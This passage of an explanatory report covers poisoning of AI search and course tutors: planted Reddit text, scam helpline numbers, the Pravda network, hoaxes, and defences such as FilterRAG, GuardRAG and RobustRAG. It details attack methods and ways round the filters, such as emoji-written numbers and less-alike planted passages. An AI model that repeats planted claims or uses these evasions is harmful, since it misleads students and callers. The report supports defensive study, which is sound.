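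After the team released a draft, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already planting text there to influence AI answers, and they changed their rules. In response, the researchers ran another simulation, using 460 questions adapted from such communities. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions and recommended a non-existent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the 460. The moderators' accounts confirm that people attempt such attacks, but not that a chatbot passed on the planted advice.

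404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* brought the study to a wider audience and described the vulnerable agents as the kind that power ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers did not attack either company's product, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. They only counted the sources that the commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited user-written pages 623 times in 5,157 citations (12.1%), and OpenAI's agent cited them 3 times in 748 (0.4%). The agents may have read more user-written pages than they cited. Still, the study's attack results are more likely to apply to Google's agent than to OpenAI's. All three open agents also wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might treat an unsupported recommendation differently.

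The obvious defence is to ignore user-written sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, the reports' average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking harms the reports, and argue that the score, which another language model assigned, barely reflects the loss of first-hand experience. That loss may matter for restaurant advice, but it would matter little for a course tutor that explains photosynthesis. Filters for odd-sounding text did worse than the blocklist because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments, so they would have removed genuine comments and kept the planted ones.

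### False support numbers

Criminals have a reason to plant telephone numbers, since a customer who asks a chatbot for an airline's helpline is likely to dial the number it gives. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an August 2025 entry in an incident database, describes people who lost money after calling numbers shown in Google's summaries. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is more a pointer to the case than proof of it. Gizmodo covered a report by the security company Aurascape on similar numbers in answers from Google and the AI search service Perplexity.

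In September 2026 the company Vigilance Security described a much larger campaign, which it calls Dark Sourcery. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the campaign than for others.

The researchers directly observed false contact details on the web. *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a news report from the Serbian outlet Kurir, describes tens of thousands of these pages, including forum posts, PDF files, reviews and imitation help pages. *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that thousands of new posts appear every day, some on government and university websites, and that the attackers write phone numbers with emojis and unusual characters to get past filters. When the researchers rang some of the numbers, the people who answered posed as support staff and offered to help with a flight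 booking or bank account. The conversation could then move on to the caller's card details.

They also gave Google and OpenAI examples of chatbots that passed on such numbers. They have not established how often this happens, and nobody knows the number of victims. The best-known figure, 374 brands, counts the companies whose names the attackers misuse. It doesn't mean that a chatbot gave out a false number for each of them. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* adds that the count comes from Vigilance's own research and is not an independent census.

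Other statements are interpretations. Vigilance's head of research believes that the attackers deliberately post on respected sites as well as in forums and reviews because AI systems give more weight to a claim when different kinds of source agree. This is plausible, for the same reason that circular citation can mislead an AI tutor, but the attackers may simply post wherever they can. The researchers also argue that AI systems keep drawing on archived copies after a site removes the original post. Old copies survive removal, as they do with Wikipedia, but someone would have to trace a false number in an answer to an archived page to prove that AI systems use such copies.

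Google told the researchers that misleading AI output was outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws, although its spam policy had covered such manipulation since May. OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible because a model's responses vary from one query to the next. Results did vary in the Cornell experiments, where the same altered page came up in some runs but not in others. But a false helpline number that appears in one answer out of five will still reach many people if enough of them ask. It would have been more useful for OpenAI to repeat each question a few dozen times and report the share of answers that gave a false number.

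TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found fraudulent shopping sites in ChatGPT's results. A fake shop can appear in a chatbot's answer without an attack on AI. Its owner may have built it to deceive people who use ordinary search, and the chatbot may have found it through search too.

### Groups that want to spoil AI systems

Some online groups post false text to make AI systems less reliable rather than to sell something, often by spoiling the text that companies collect for training. Any effect on answers is unconfirmed, and no published case seems to trace a wrong answer from a commercial chatbot to such a campaign.

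The training experiments suggest why an effect would be hard to achieve and prove. Few of the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied would reach a training set, and instruction tuning weakened the effect of planted claims. Nonsense scattered across many subjects would also supply little text about any one of them. A group that agreed on one false fact about an obscure subject would have a better chance, particularly with systems that search the web, where Germain succeeded alone.

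### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has audited chatbots with such false claims and found that they repeat some of them. It takes this as a sign that the network publishes text so that AI systems will pick it up. Critics writing in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* prefer the explanation that chatbots fall back on such sites when a question is so obscure that hardly any better source covers it.

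The two explanations are compatible. Germain deliberately seeded the web, and it worked because no better source existed. An operation trying to influence chatbots would benefit from looking for such gaps. The real disagreement is over how much a large number of articles achieves where good sources do exist, and a list of repeated claims can't settle that. Repetition also doesn't prove that a site intended to influence chatbots, since a search engine could find the same text if the site had published it as propaganda for human readers.

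Different methods can also produce very different rates for the same chatbots. An auditor who starts with claims the network has promoted will often ask about details that few other outlets have covered. Ordinary questions about the same war would bring up far more reliable reporting. Sample size also matters, because with 30 questions put once to one chatbot, a single answer changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points.

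Auditors also disagree because they score answers differently. If a chatbot links to a Pravda site but warns that the claim there is false, an auditor who counts citations will record a failure, while one who counts endorsed falsehoods will record a success. A chatbot may also repeat a false claim without citing the network, perhaps because it found the claim elsewhere, so figures for repeated claims and for links to the network measure different things.

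NPR published a newer test, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, at the end of August 2026. It worked with two NewsGuard researchers on 30 questions about false claims that Russia, China or Iran had spread, and they put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. NPR reviewed the answers itself, using fact-checks from NewsGuard, and concluded that the chatbots had done "surprisingly well".

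The result counts against the idea that false stories from state campaigns now routinely reach users. It is also notable because NewsGuard, which has warned about seeding, helped choose the questions. But it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. The claims all dated from December 2025 to July 2026 and concerned current events. One falsely blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. News organisations are likely to cover an event like that widely, so a chatbot would have plenty of accurate pages to find. Critics would therefore predict the good result, but it could also mean that companies have started to filter out known propaganda sites. The test also covered three countries' campaigns, so it doesn't directly repeat an audit of the Pravda network.

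A better test would pair each claim that the network had repeated hundreds of times with one that it had published only once or twice and that had a similar amount of reliable coverage. If chatbots repeated the first kind more often, volume would matter. If they repeated both kinds equally often, and repeated them more only where reliable coverage was thin, the critics would have the stronger case.

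### Invented studies and encyclopedia hoaxes

A false claim does more damage when it comes from a source that people trust. One of Germain's examples was an answer about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online. He named neither the product nor the chatbot in the interview, so outsiders can't check the case. Faking a study takes little skill. A made-up study can have the layout, vocabulary and references of a real one, and a *preprint server*, which publishes papers before peer review, could host it at a respectable web address.

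Encyclopedia hoaxes are better documented, but their effect on chatbots is not. Zhang and colleagues describe the "Zhemao hoaxes" on Chinese Wikipedia, where one editor wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history. The hoaxes came to light in 2022, after more than ten years, and snapshots of the site taken during that period may have carried some of them into training data. The editor almost certainly wasn't targeting chatbots, so the hoaxes fall outside the definition of poisoning, but an attacker could use the same method.

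To show that a chatbot had learned such a fact, a researcher would need a claim that appeared nowhere else and a record of the chatbot's answers before the claim was online. The South Dakota contest met the first requirement because Germain invented it. Most hoaxes are discovered only after other websites have copied them, and by then nobody can tell which copy a chatbot used.

### From single cases to a rate

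All these cases began with someone looking for a failure. Germain chose a subject with no competition, the Cornell team chose pages that agents often retrieve, and Vigilance searched for planted numbers. Failed attempts seldom make the news, and Notopoulos's did so largely because Germain had succeeded. The cases establish that one person with a website can change the answers of widely used systems. To find out how often users receive planted answers, one would need to know

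share of planted answers = share of questions on targeted subjects × P(page returned) × P(claim repeated, given that the page was returned)

The Cornell study gives 22% to 37% for the last two factors together, under conditions that favour the attacker. The first factor is unknown and greatly affects the result. Planted text would affect 0.02% to 0.04% of answers if one question in 1,000 concerned a targeted subject, and between 1% and 2% if one in 20 did.

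For a school, the first factor depends on how the tutor is designed. A tutor that searches only the course textbook won't retrieve Germain's website or a comment on Reddit, whereas one with open web search may retrieve both. For public chatbots, a researcher could randomly sample real questions and check the pages behind each answer. Google and OpenAI have the logs for such a study, but neither appears to have published one.

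## Evidence from tutoring systems and their students

The course tutors in recent research papers answer from files that a teacher or developer has chosen, so false text has to enter through those files. How much harm it does depends partly on whether students notice that an answer is wrong.

### Four tutors and their sources

Ostrowska and colleagues' Moodle plug-in keeps each course's data separate, so a bad document in one course shouldn't affect answers in another. Teachers must approve the quizzes and study guides it generates, but chat answers go straight to the student. The developers call the course materials verified, although the only check they describe is the teacher's decision to upload a file.

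*Cipherbot* (Azem, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assistant that sixteen undergraduates used for eight weeks. The assistant labels each exchange "answered" or "not answered", depending on whether the uploaded material supports the response. The label helps a teacher find gaps in the material but, like a faithfulness score, doesn't show whether the material is true.

At the American Society for Engineering Education conference, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented AI-Tutor, which checks homework and explains concepts in two engineering courses. In autumn 2025, 118 students chose to use it and generated more than 10,000 interactions. One test of its technical accuracy is whether a response correctly retrieves the information supplied to the system, so a response that faithfully copied a poisoned passage would pass.

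The fourth system, Rori, teaches mathematics over WhatsApp, mainly to middle-school students in West Africa and Rwanda. In *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025) gave it a free prealgebra textbook as its knowledge base and had it retrieve one section per question (k = 1).

| Tutor | Knowledge base | Who adds to it | What students see of the source |
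|---|---|---|---|
| Moodle plug-in | Course files | Teachers | Page number and text fragment |
| Cipherbot | Notes, slides, articles, recordings | Teachers | Links to the material |
| AI-Tutor | Course materials | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
| Rori | One open textbook | Developers | The tutor's chat message |

None of the four descriptions includes a search of the open web, but the language model's own knowledge is harder to keep out. The Moodle plug-in scored 0.92 for faithfulness in its quick-answer mode, so some statements had no support in the retrieved passages.

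Rori's developers wanted its answers to draw on both a textbook and the model's own knowledge. They tested three prompts on 51 real student questions. The first left out the textbook, the second invited the model to use the retrieved textbook section if it was relevant, and the third told the model to refer to that section. Nine educators and designers of teaching software ranked the answers. They preferred answers from the second prompt to those from the third in 64% of comparisons, and to those from the first in 57.5%. On a scale from 0 (not based on the section) to 2 (fully based on it), the answers averaged 0.52 for the first prompt, 0.59 for the second and 0.90 for the third.

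The answers people liked best were thus hardly closer to the textbook than answers written without it. Under that prompt, a false sentence in the textbook would often not reach a student, while false claims the model had learned in training would get through more easily. Poor retrieval may explain part of the result, since raters judged only a third of the retrieved sections at least partly relevant to the question.

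### Ways in for false text

The systems' designs suggest several routes into a tutor's knowledge base, but the papers don't report attacks that used them.

Teachers' uploads are the most obvious route for poisoned material. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected records of 217 chatbots that educators in higher education had built on Playlab, a non-profit platform where teachers write instructions in plain language and attach files. Of the 35 chatbots that reached their intended users, 32 had at least one attached file, such as a syllabus or textbook. Any attached handout becomes course material, wherever it came from. Recordings are even harder to check, because somebody has to listen to them in full.

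Cipherbot also writes a summary and a set of questions and answers from each file and shows them to students. A false opening year could therefore appear in revision material that a student reads without asking the tutor anything. An operator who removes the handout would have to make sure these texts are deleted too.

A new teacher may also inherit a course folder that three predecessors filled, with no record of where they found each document or why they included it. Even without an attack, such a folder can contain a retracted paper or an old wiki page, and an attacker's file would attract little attention among the rest.

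Students supply files as well. Liu and colleagues recorded 900 conversations with intended users, who uploaded 143 files. A file that stays within one student's conversation can mislead only that student. The danger is greater if the software stores submissions in a shared collection, or if a teacher adds a good essay to the course as a model answer. Even a good essay may have taken its date for the mill from an unreliable source.

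Open textbooks serve many tutors at once. Rori and one of the busiest Playlab chatbots, a physics tutor, each use a book from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. An error in the publisher's own edition would reach the tutors' users, but thousands of readers would also have a chance to spot it. An attacker would probably find it easier to put an altered copy on another website and wait for a teacher to download it.

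Someone with a stolen staff account can alter files as an insider can. On a platform like Playlab, the account also controls the chatbot's written instructions. An intruder could add a line to them giving the mill's opening year as 1864, without changing any document. The student would get the same wrong answer, but this isn't knowledge-base poisoning, and a check of the files would miss it.

### How teacher-made chatbots fail

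Liu and colleagues sorted the failures in the 900 conversations into 29 types. Two researchers labelled a sample of 45 by hand, and a language model whose output agreed well with their joint labels classified the rest. Most of the common failures did not involve sources. In 53.8% of conversations the chatbot skipped a step the teacher had required, in 37.1% it overloaded the student with information or questions, and in 16.6% it did something the teacher had forbidden.

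Two types of failure are relevant to poisoning. *Incorrect content*, which covers false statements, miscalculations and wrongly graded answers, occurred in 91 conversations (10.1%). In a *grounding failure*, the chatbot ignores or misreads the material it was given, for example by marking an essay against general criteria when the teacher has attached a rubric. Grounding failures occurred in no more than 10% of conversations.

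A grounding failure is nearly the opposite of successful poisoning, which needs the chatbot to read the attached file and rely on it. If the file is false, a chatbot that ignores it may even do better. The false opening date for a small town's mill would count as incorrect content only if the judge recognised it as false, which a language model is unlikely to do. The study doesn't separate errors that came from attached files from those the model made on its own, so the 10.1% can't serve as an estimate of errors caused by bad sources.

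It does give an idea of the ordinary error rate against which a teacher would have to spot an attack. If one conversation in ten already contains an error, a poisoned handout that causes errors in one in a hundred will be hard to notice. Error rates can be higher in technical subjects. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o gave correct responses in 74.7% of cases before the researchers improved the set-up.

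Testing by teachers is also brief. The educators who built the Playlab chatbots spent a median of 1.3 minutes on each conversation and sent three messages. That may be enough to see that a chatbot works, but a teacher would ask about the one fact an attacker had changed only by chance.

Five chatbots accounted for 56.4% of the conversations. Four of the ten busiest answered questions about the syllabus, deadlines and similar matters. An attacker could make a whole class lose marks by putting a wrong submission date in a copied syllabus, without falsifying any history or physics.

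Liu and colleagues then added instructions to ten of the chatbots and compared them with the originals, using 200 paid college students who acted as the intended users. Incorrect content appeared in 10.3% of conversations with the originals and 2.1% with the modified versions. One added instruction was to base claims on the available evidence, which should reduce invented answers but gives no protection when the evidence is false. The experiment couldn't test this because, in the configuration the researchers describe, the model received the names of attached files without their contents.

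### Whether students notice

Students tend to rate these tutors highly. The 18 people who tried the Moodle plug-in, most of them students, rated its resistance to invented answers at 4.44 out of 5. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *WIP* that 90.9% of responses about an earlier circuit-analysis tutor expressed satisfaction. Such ratings show that students trust a tutor, but a student who had learned a false date from the tutor would presumably rate the tutor just as highly.

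A team including Tiffany Li measured detection more directly by exposing learners to factual errors in a chatbot's responses. Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error on average, according to Stevens News, Stevens Institute of Technology's press service. They had a report button under every response, a small cash bonus for using it and the means to check the answers. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* describes the study as a quasi-experiment, meaning that it lacked full random assignment. Some learners may also have noticed an error without reporting it.

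A rate of 15% is poor protection for one student, but a class has many. If each of n students who see the same false answer reports it with probability r, independently of the others, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For 30 students, this is over 99% with r = 0.15 but 26% with r = 0.01. The figure for a poisoned tutor is probably closer to 26%. Learners in the experiment could consult other material that contradicted the chatbot, whereas a student who opens the citation behind a poisoned answer finds a page that confirms it. Few students would already know the mill's date, and the rest would probably miss the error together, so their reports wouldn't be independent either.

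General warnings to students seem to achieve little. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave final-year school students mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. Reading a text beforehand on how ChatGPT works and where it fails didn't reduce reliance on it among a randomly chosen group. Puzzles are a fairly favourable test because students can work out the answers without knowing any special facts.

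*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Whenever a child's design was vague or inconsistent, the software deliberately rewrote the chatbot's replies so that they stayed fluent but became materially wrong. The screen gave no sign of this, and the children couldn't switch it off. The errors stopped once the design had improved enough.

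The researchers don't report what share of the errors children caught. Middle-school and high-school students said afterwards that they understood such errors better, but this was a self-assessment. One middle-school student noticed that the chatbot "started hallucinating a lot", added a rule that it should always double-check its information, and thought the rule had helped. The rule may instead have helped by making the design more specific, which made the software stop inserting errors. A child could wrongly conclude that telling a chatbot to check its facts makes it accurate.

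Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. A student who made one of the ten called it "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do. Some students also said they would trust a chatbot more if it drew on uploaded textbooks or cited its sources. That trust is sensible when the risk is that the chatbot will invent an answer, but it would make a poisoned document more convincing.

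Students don't always turn to another source when a chatbot's answer obviously fails. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 students access to a chatbot during an exercise that it couldn't solve directly. Of the 23 who used it, most eventually asked for a complete solution. Many then submitted wrong code, got an error and went back to the same chatbot for a correction. Errors can be harder to notice outside programming, since a false date in an essay produces no error message.

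### Whether errors change what students learn

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of machine-written feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes slips that students can easily spot from well-phrased but wrong explanations. The researchers assume that the wrong explanations do more lasting damage and that students might even learn from the slips. Both assumptions are plausible, but the study didn't measure what students remembered. Most poisoned answers would be well-phrased but wrong explanations, because the tutor would deliver the false claim in its usual confident style.

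Trials that measure learning usually test the overall effect of access to a chatbot, without separating out the effect of its errors. The Hechinger Report describes one in which Turkish high-school students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test. They may have learned less because they relied on the chatbot instead of thinking through the problems, so the result doesn't measure the harm from wrong answers. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026), chatbot answers to multiple-choice questions helped students on some tasks and hindered them on others. The researchers want a larger study before drawing statistical conclusions.

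The Stevens experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of errors. According to the university, wrong information affected learning and lowered performance on practice problems. *Supporting Learners Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, a follow-up, tested two possible remedies. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A less wordy chatbot made errors of logic easier to detect, but learners did not consult other resources more often. A constant warning gives students no reason to doubt a false date more than a true one.

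No published trial seems to have measured what students remember after a tutor repeats a falsehood from its own course material. Researchers could randomly assign students to two versions of a tutor that differ in a single harmless fact, test everyone a week later without the tutor, and then correct the error. Half the students in each group could be able to open the citation, which would show whether a supporting page makes students more likely to remember the false fact.

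### What general attacks can tell a school

There appears to be no published experiment that poisons a course tutor and measures its answers, and no documented attack on a tutor in use. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because a planted error looks like any other mistake, and a school that found one might correct the file without telling anybody.

The basic mechanism of poisoning carries over from other retrieval systems to AI tutors, because every upload route above gives someone access to the document collection. Cipherbot runs on GPT-4o-mini, the default model in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where a single well-written passage usually produced the false answer. Xu and colleagues point out that planted content can also persist across questions and sessions, so a document added to a course in September could still mislead students revising in January.

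The success rates carry over less well. Rori retrieves a single section, so a planted text that ranked first would be the only retrieved text the model received, which favours the attacker. But the model makes limited use of that section, and this would weaken the attack. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Tutors also do things that the laboratory attacks didn't target. The Moodle plug-in has a mode that guides students with questions instead of giving them the answer. An attack success rate has little meaning there, but the tutor might still lead a student towards 1864 and then confirm it. A homework checker using a poisoned worked solution could tell a student with the right answer that it was wrong. This error might be easier to detect than a false fact, because a student who has done the calculation has a reason to argue.

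Teachers may notice errors that the operator of a public chatbot would miss. Cipherbot lets them read every conversation, and AI-Tutor summarises students' common difficulties for them. If twenty exam scripts give the same wrong year for the mill, the marker will probably want to know where the error came from, but the students will already have learned it by then.

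## Tests of filters and voting over retrieved passages

Some defences sit between the retriever and the language model, where they discard suspicious passages or limit their influence before the student sees an answer. They use a passage's text rather than its source, so they can in principle catch a poisoned handout from an insider that would pass any source check. But a false date reads just like a true one, so these methods have to rely on side effects of an attack, such as odd wording or several passages that are too similar.

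### Odd wording and crowded wording

The oldest filters remove text with high perplexity, a measure of how hard it is to predict. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured the perplexity of several kinds of planted document. Untouched documents from Natural Questions scored 143. Documents with program-generated strings of tokens tuned to one retriever scored 5,726, which a filter would easily catch. But documents that contained the question itself scored 119, and documents that a language model had reworded to attract the retriever scored 74. A perplexity limit low enough to exclude these last two kinds would exclude ordinary documents first.

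Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked for crowded wording instead. A planted passage has to resemble the question and also state the attacker's answer, so it tends to pack the words of both into a small space. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. It then calculates

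density = occurrences of words that match the question or that answer / number of different words in the passage

Words match if they are close enough in meaning. A passage's density is the number of times matching words occur in it divided by its number of different words, and the filter discards any passage with a density of 0.2 or more. A planted passage about the mill with 40 different words and 12 matches has a density of 0.30, so the filter discards it. A textbook passage with 100 different words and 12 matches has a density of 0.12, so the filter keeps it.

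The researchers tested the filter on PoisonedRAG's passages, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. With GPT-4, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 2% to 9% of responses even without an attack, so the filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

The test was easy in one respect. For each question, the researchers supplied two planted and two clean passages, and the model needed two, so a perfect filter would always leave exactly enough clean text. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, such a filter would have left almost nothing unless the system searched further down the ranking.

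The results also depend heavily on the density limit. These are the figures for MS-MARCO with GPT-4:

| Density limit | Planted share of the passages used | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28% |

With the limit at 0.1, the filter stops almost every planted passage but discards so many good ones that more than a third of the answers are wrong or missing. A school would have to find the right limit for its own documents without a collection of known attacks to test against. The filter could be especially likely to discard revision cards, timelines and glossaries because, like planted passages, they answer a likely question in very few words.

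A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the fixed limit with a trained classifier that uses density, perplexity and two other measurements. It kept accuracy with GPT-4 within about two points of the clean system, but the researchers had trained it on imitations of the attack they tested it against. Edemacu and colleagues conclude that their methods come within 0.2% of the original system's performance, but that is the smallest gap in their results. When the attacker tuned the passages to the retriever, accuracy on HotpotQA with GPT-4 was 73% for FilterRAG and 75% for ML-FilterRAG, compared with 91% for the clean system.

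The researchers did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it. One of their experiments suggests that such an attacker might begin by varying the wording of planted passages. When the filter counted only exact word matches, 41.5% of the passages it let through to the model were planted, so the filter relies heavily on matching synonyms. The small model also has to read every candidate passage, and the researchers did not measure how long that takes.

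### Text that attracts the retriever

RAGPart and RAGMask deal with documents that are unrelated to the question but contain *bait*, text added to make the retriever return them. A seller might add bait to make a product appear in searches for something else.

RAGPart reduces the effect of text that attackers add to a document to get it retrieved. In its main setting, it cuts each document into five fragments, turns each fragment into an embedding, and averages the embeddings for each of the ten possible combinations of three fragments. It then searches all ten sets of averages and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Fragments of an unpoisoned document usually concern the same subject, so averaging changes little, but attack text in one fragment loses much of its influence on retrieval.

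Pathmanathan and colleagues calculated when this should work, assuming that an average is dangerous only if it includes at least two fragments with bait. If two of the five fragments contain bait, three of the ten averages are dangerous, so the safe ones are still the majority. If three fragments contain bait, seven averages are dangerous and the method should fail.

RAGMask runs at query time. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides a short stretch of each, and measures the document's similarity to the question again. If the similarity drops sharply, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It repeats this along the whole of each document, then ranks the cleaned documents again.

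The researchers tested both methods on Natural Questions and on a collection of financial questions, using four retrievers. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one planted document, even if no answer changed. The table shows the Natural Questions results, averaged over the four retrievers, for attacks in which a language model had blended the bait into the document.

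| Measure | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for which a planted document came up | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| Questions for which a correct document came up, without an attack | 74% | 49% | 61% |

Both methods nearly eliminated the attack, but they also made the retriever miss more correct documents, as the second row shows. With RAGPart, it found no correct document for about half of the questions, compared with about a quarter without it, yet the paper describes the retriever's usefulness as preserved. RAGMask did better, although its two figures come from different settings, with longer stretches of text hidden in the attack test. A separate test on the financial questions used the same lengths for both measurements. The strictest setting cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 7%, but the share of questions with a correct document also fell, from 74% to 66%. A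 looser setting lost no correct documents but let the attack succeed 49% of the time.

RAGPart needs ten embeddings per document and ten searches per question, which takes little compute once the embeddings exist. RAGMask needs more compute per question. With 20 candidate documents of 500 tokens each and hidden stretches of 10 tokens, it runs the embedding model 1,000 extra times. These runs can happen in parallel, and embedding models are much smaller than the models that write answers.

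Neither method offers much protection against a false year for the mill. A passage that gives 1864 is about the mill's opening, so its high score is justified. Deleting the words that match the question would damage the textbook's passage in the same way. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a retriever can't be expected to reject a document that puts Mount Everest in Spain.

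### Groups of similar passages

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually makes them say much the same thing. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checked this in 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the planted passages were closer on average to each other than to the genuine ones.

The GuardRAG defence retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops near-identical copies. It then measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. It uses the midpoint of that gap as the distance limit for grouping passages into a cluster. For a question about a footballer's award, five planted passages were all within 0.36 of a neighbour, while the others were all at least 0.61 from their nearest neighbours. The limit was therefore 0.49, and the planted passages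 formed a cluster by themselves.

GuardRAG gives every cluster of three or more passages a suspicion score:

score = similarity to the question × log(number of passages + 1) × compactness

Compactness is higher when the passages lie closer to the centre of their cluster. GuardRAG deletes the cluster with the highest score, and the model answers from the remaining passages. With five PoisonedRAG passages per question and six language models, the average attack success rate was 4% on HotpotQA, 1% on Natural Questions and 8% on MS-MARCO.

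The researchers also tested two attacks designed to get past GuardRAG, using HotpotQA and Llama-2-13B, a small open model. In the first, they split the five planted passages into groups of three and two with different content, and GuardRAG still cut the success rate from 76% to 6%. In the second, a program wrote 15 candidate passages and used GuardRAG's responses to choose five that were less alike. This attack succeeded for 23% of questions with GuardRAG and 77% without it, and only 64% of answers were correct with GuardRAG on. GuardRAG still helped against an attacker who could test passages against it, but much less than the main results suggest.

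Honest sources that agree can look just like an attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed 36% of the good passages and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on the unaltered collection. In another case, GuardRAG grouped five planted and four correct passages about a Pennsylvania town's county into one cluster and deleted all nine. The model still named the right county, presumably from its training, which would not help with facts it had never learned.

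This conflicts with the most promising laboratory result, that additional correct passages weakened most attacks. If a school adds two local histories that agree with the textbook about the mill, and an attacker plants one false passage, the three correct passages might form a compact cluster. The planted passage could not form a cluster of three alone, so GuardRAG could delete the correct passages and keep the false one.

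### Separate answers and a vote

Voting does not require the system to decide which passages are suspicious. In an ordinary system, the language model reads all the passages together, so an instruction in one planted passage can lead it to disregard the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which uses an approach called *isolate-then-aggregate*. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore spoil only the answer drawn from it, not those drawn from other passages.

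If each answer counts as one vote, a short calculation shows how much poison the system can withstand. Let a be the number of votes for the leading answer and b the number for the runner-up. An attacker replaces k′ passages. In the worst case, all k′ had supported the leading answer and all the replacements support the runner-up, so one side loses k′ votes and the other gains k′. The leading answer still wins if

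a − k′ > b + k′, or a − b > 2k′

An answer still wins after an attacker replaces k′ passages if it originally led by more than 2k′ votes. If the mill tutor retrieves five passages and all of them give 1846, that answer leads by five votes.

| Passages replaced | Votes for 1846 | Votes for 1864 | Tutor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1846 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1846 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1846 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1864 |

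If all five retrieved passages give 1846, that year leads by five votes. Each false passage that replaces a true one can cut the lead by two, so the tutor withstands two false passages, but three would outvote the remaining two. One passage without a date weakens this guarantee. If four passages give 1846 and the fifth gives no year, the lead is four, and two replacements could produce a tie.

Xiang and colleagues count slightly differently, because their attacker adds passages that push the lowest-ranked ones out of the results. They look only at the k − k′ passages certain to remain and require a lead of more than k′ among those. Unlike the filters in this section, both rules guarantee that the result holds whatever the false passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

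Simple voting suits multiple-choice questions, but two free-text answers can agree without using the same words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages in its prompt. Another version runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.

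Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions about recent news, with ten web passages per question, one of which the attacker controlled. With the keyword version and a small Mistral model, RobustRAG answered 71% of the questions correctly without an attack, about the same as an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would remain correct whatever the attacker wrote. Against PoisonedRAG's passages, RobustRAG answered 72% correctly, and the attack success rate was 15%, compared with 80% for the ordinary system. A cleverer attacker who controlled one passage might push accuracy lower, but not below 38% on these questions. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, the researchers could not prove that any answer would remain correct.

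RobustRAG lowers the quality of longer answers more. For short biographies, the score given by another language model fell from 78 to 65 out of 100 with keywords, and to 71 with the better of the two probability settings. RobustRAG's model also reads each passage alone, but a student who asks why the mill closed may need to combine one passage about the railway with another about the price of flour. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. In their tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

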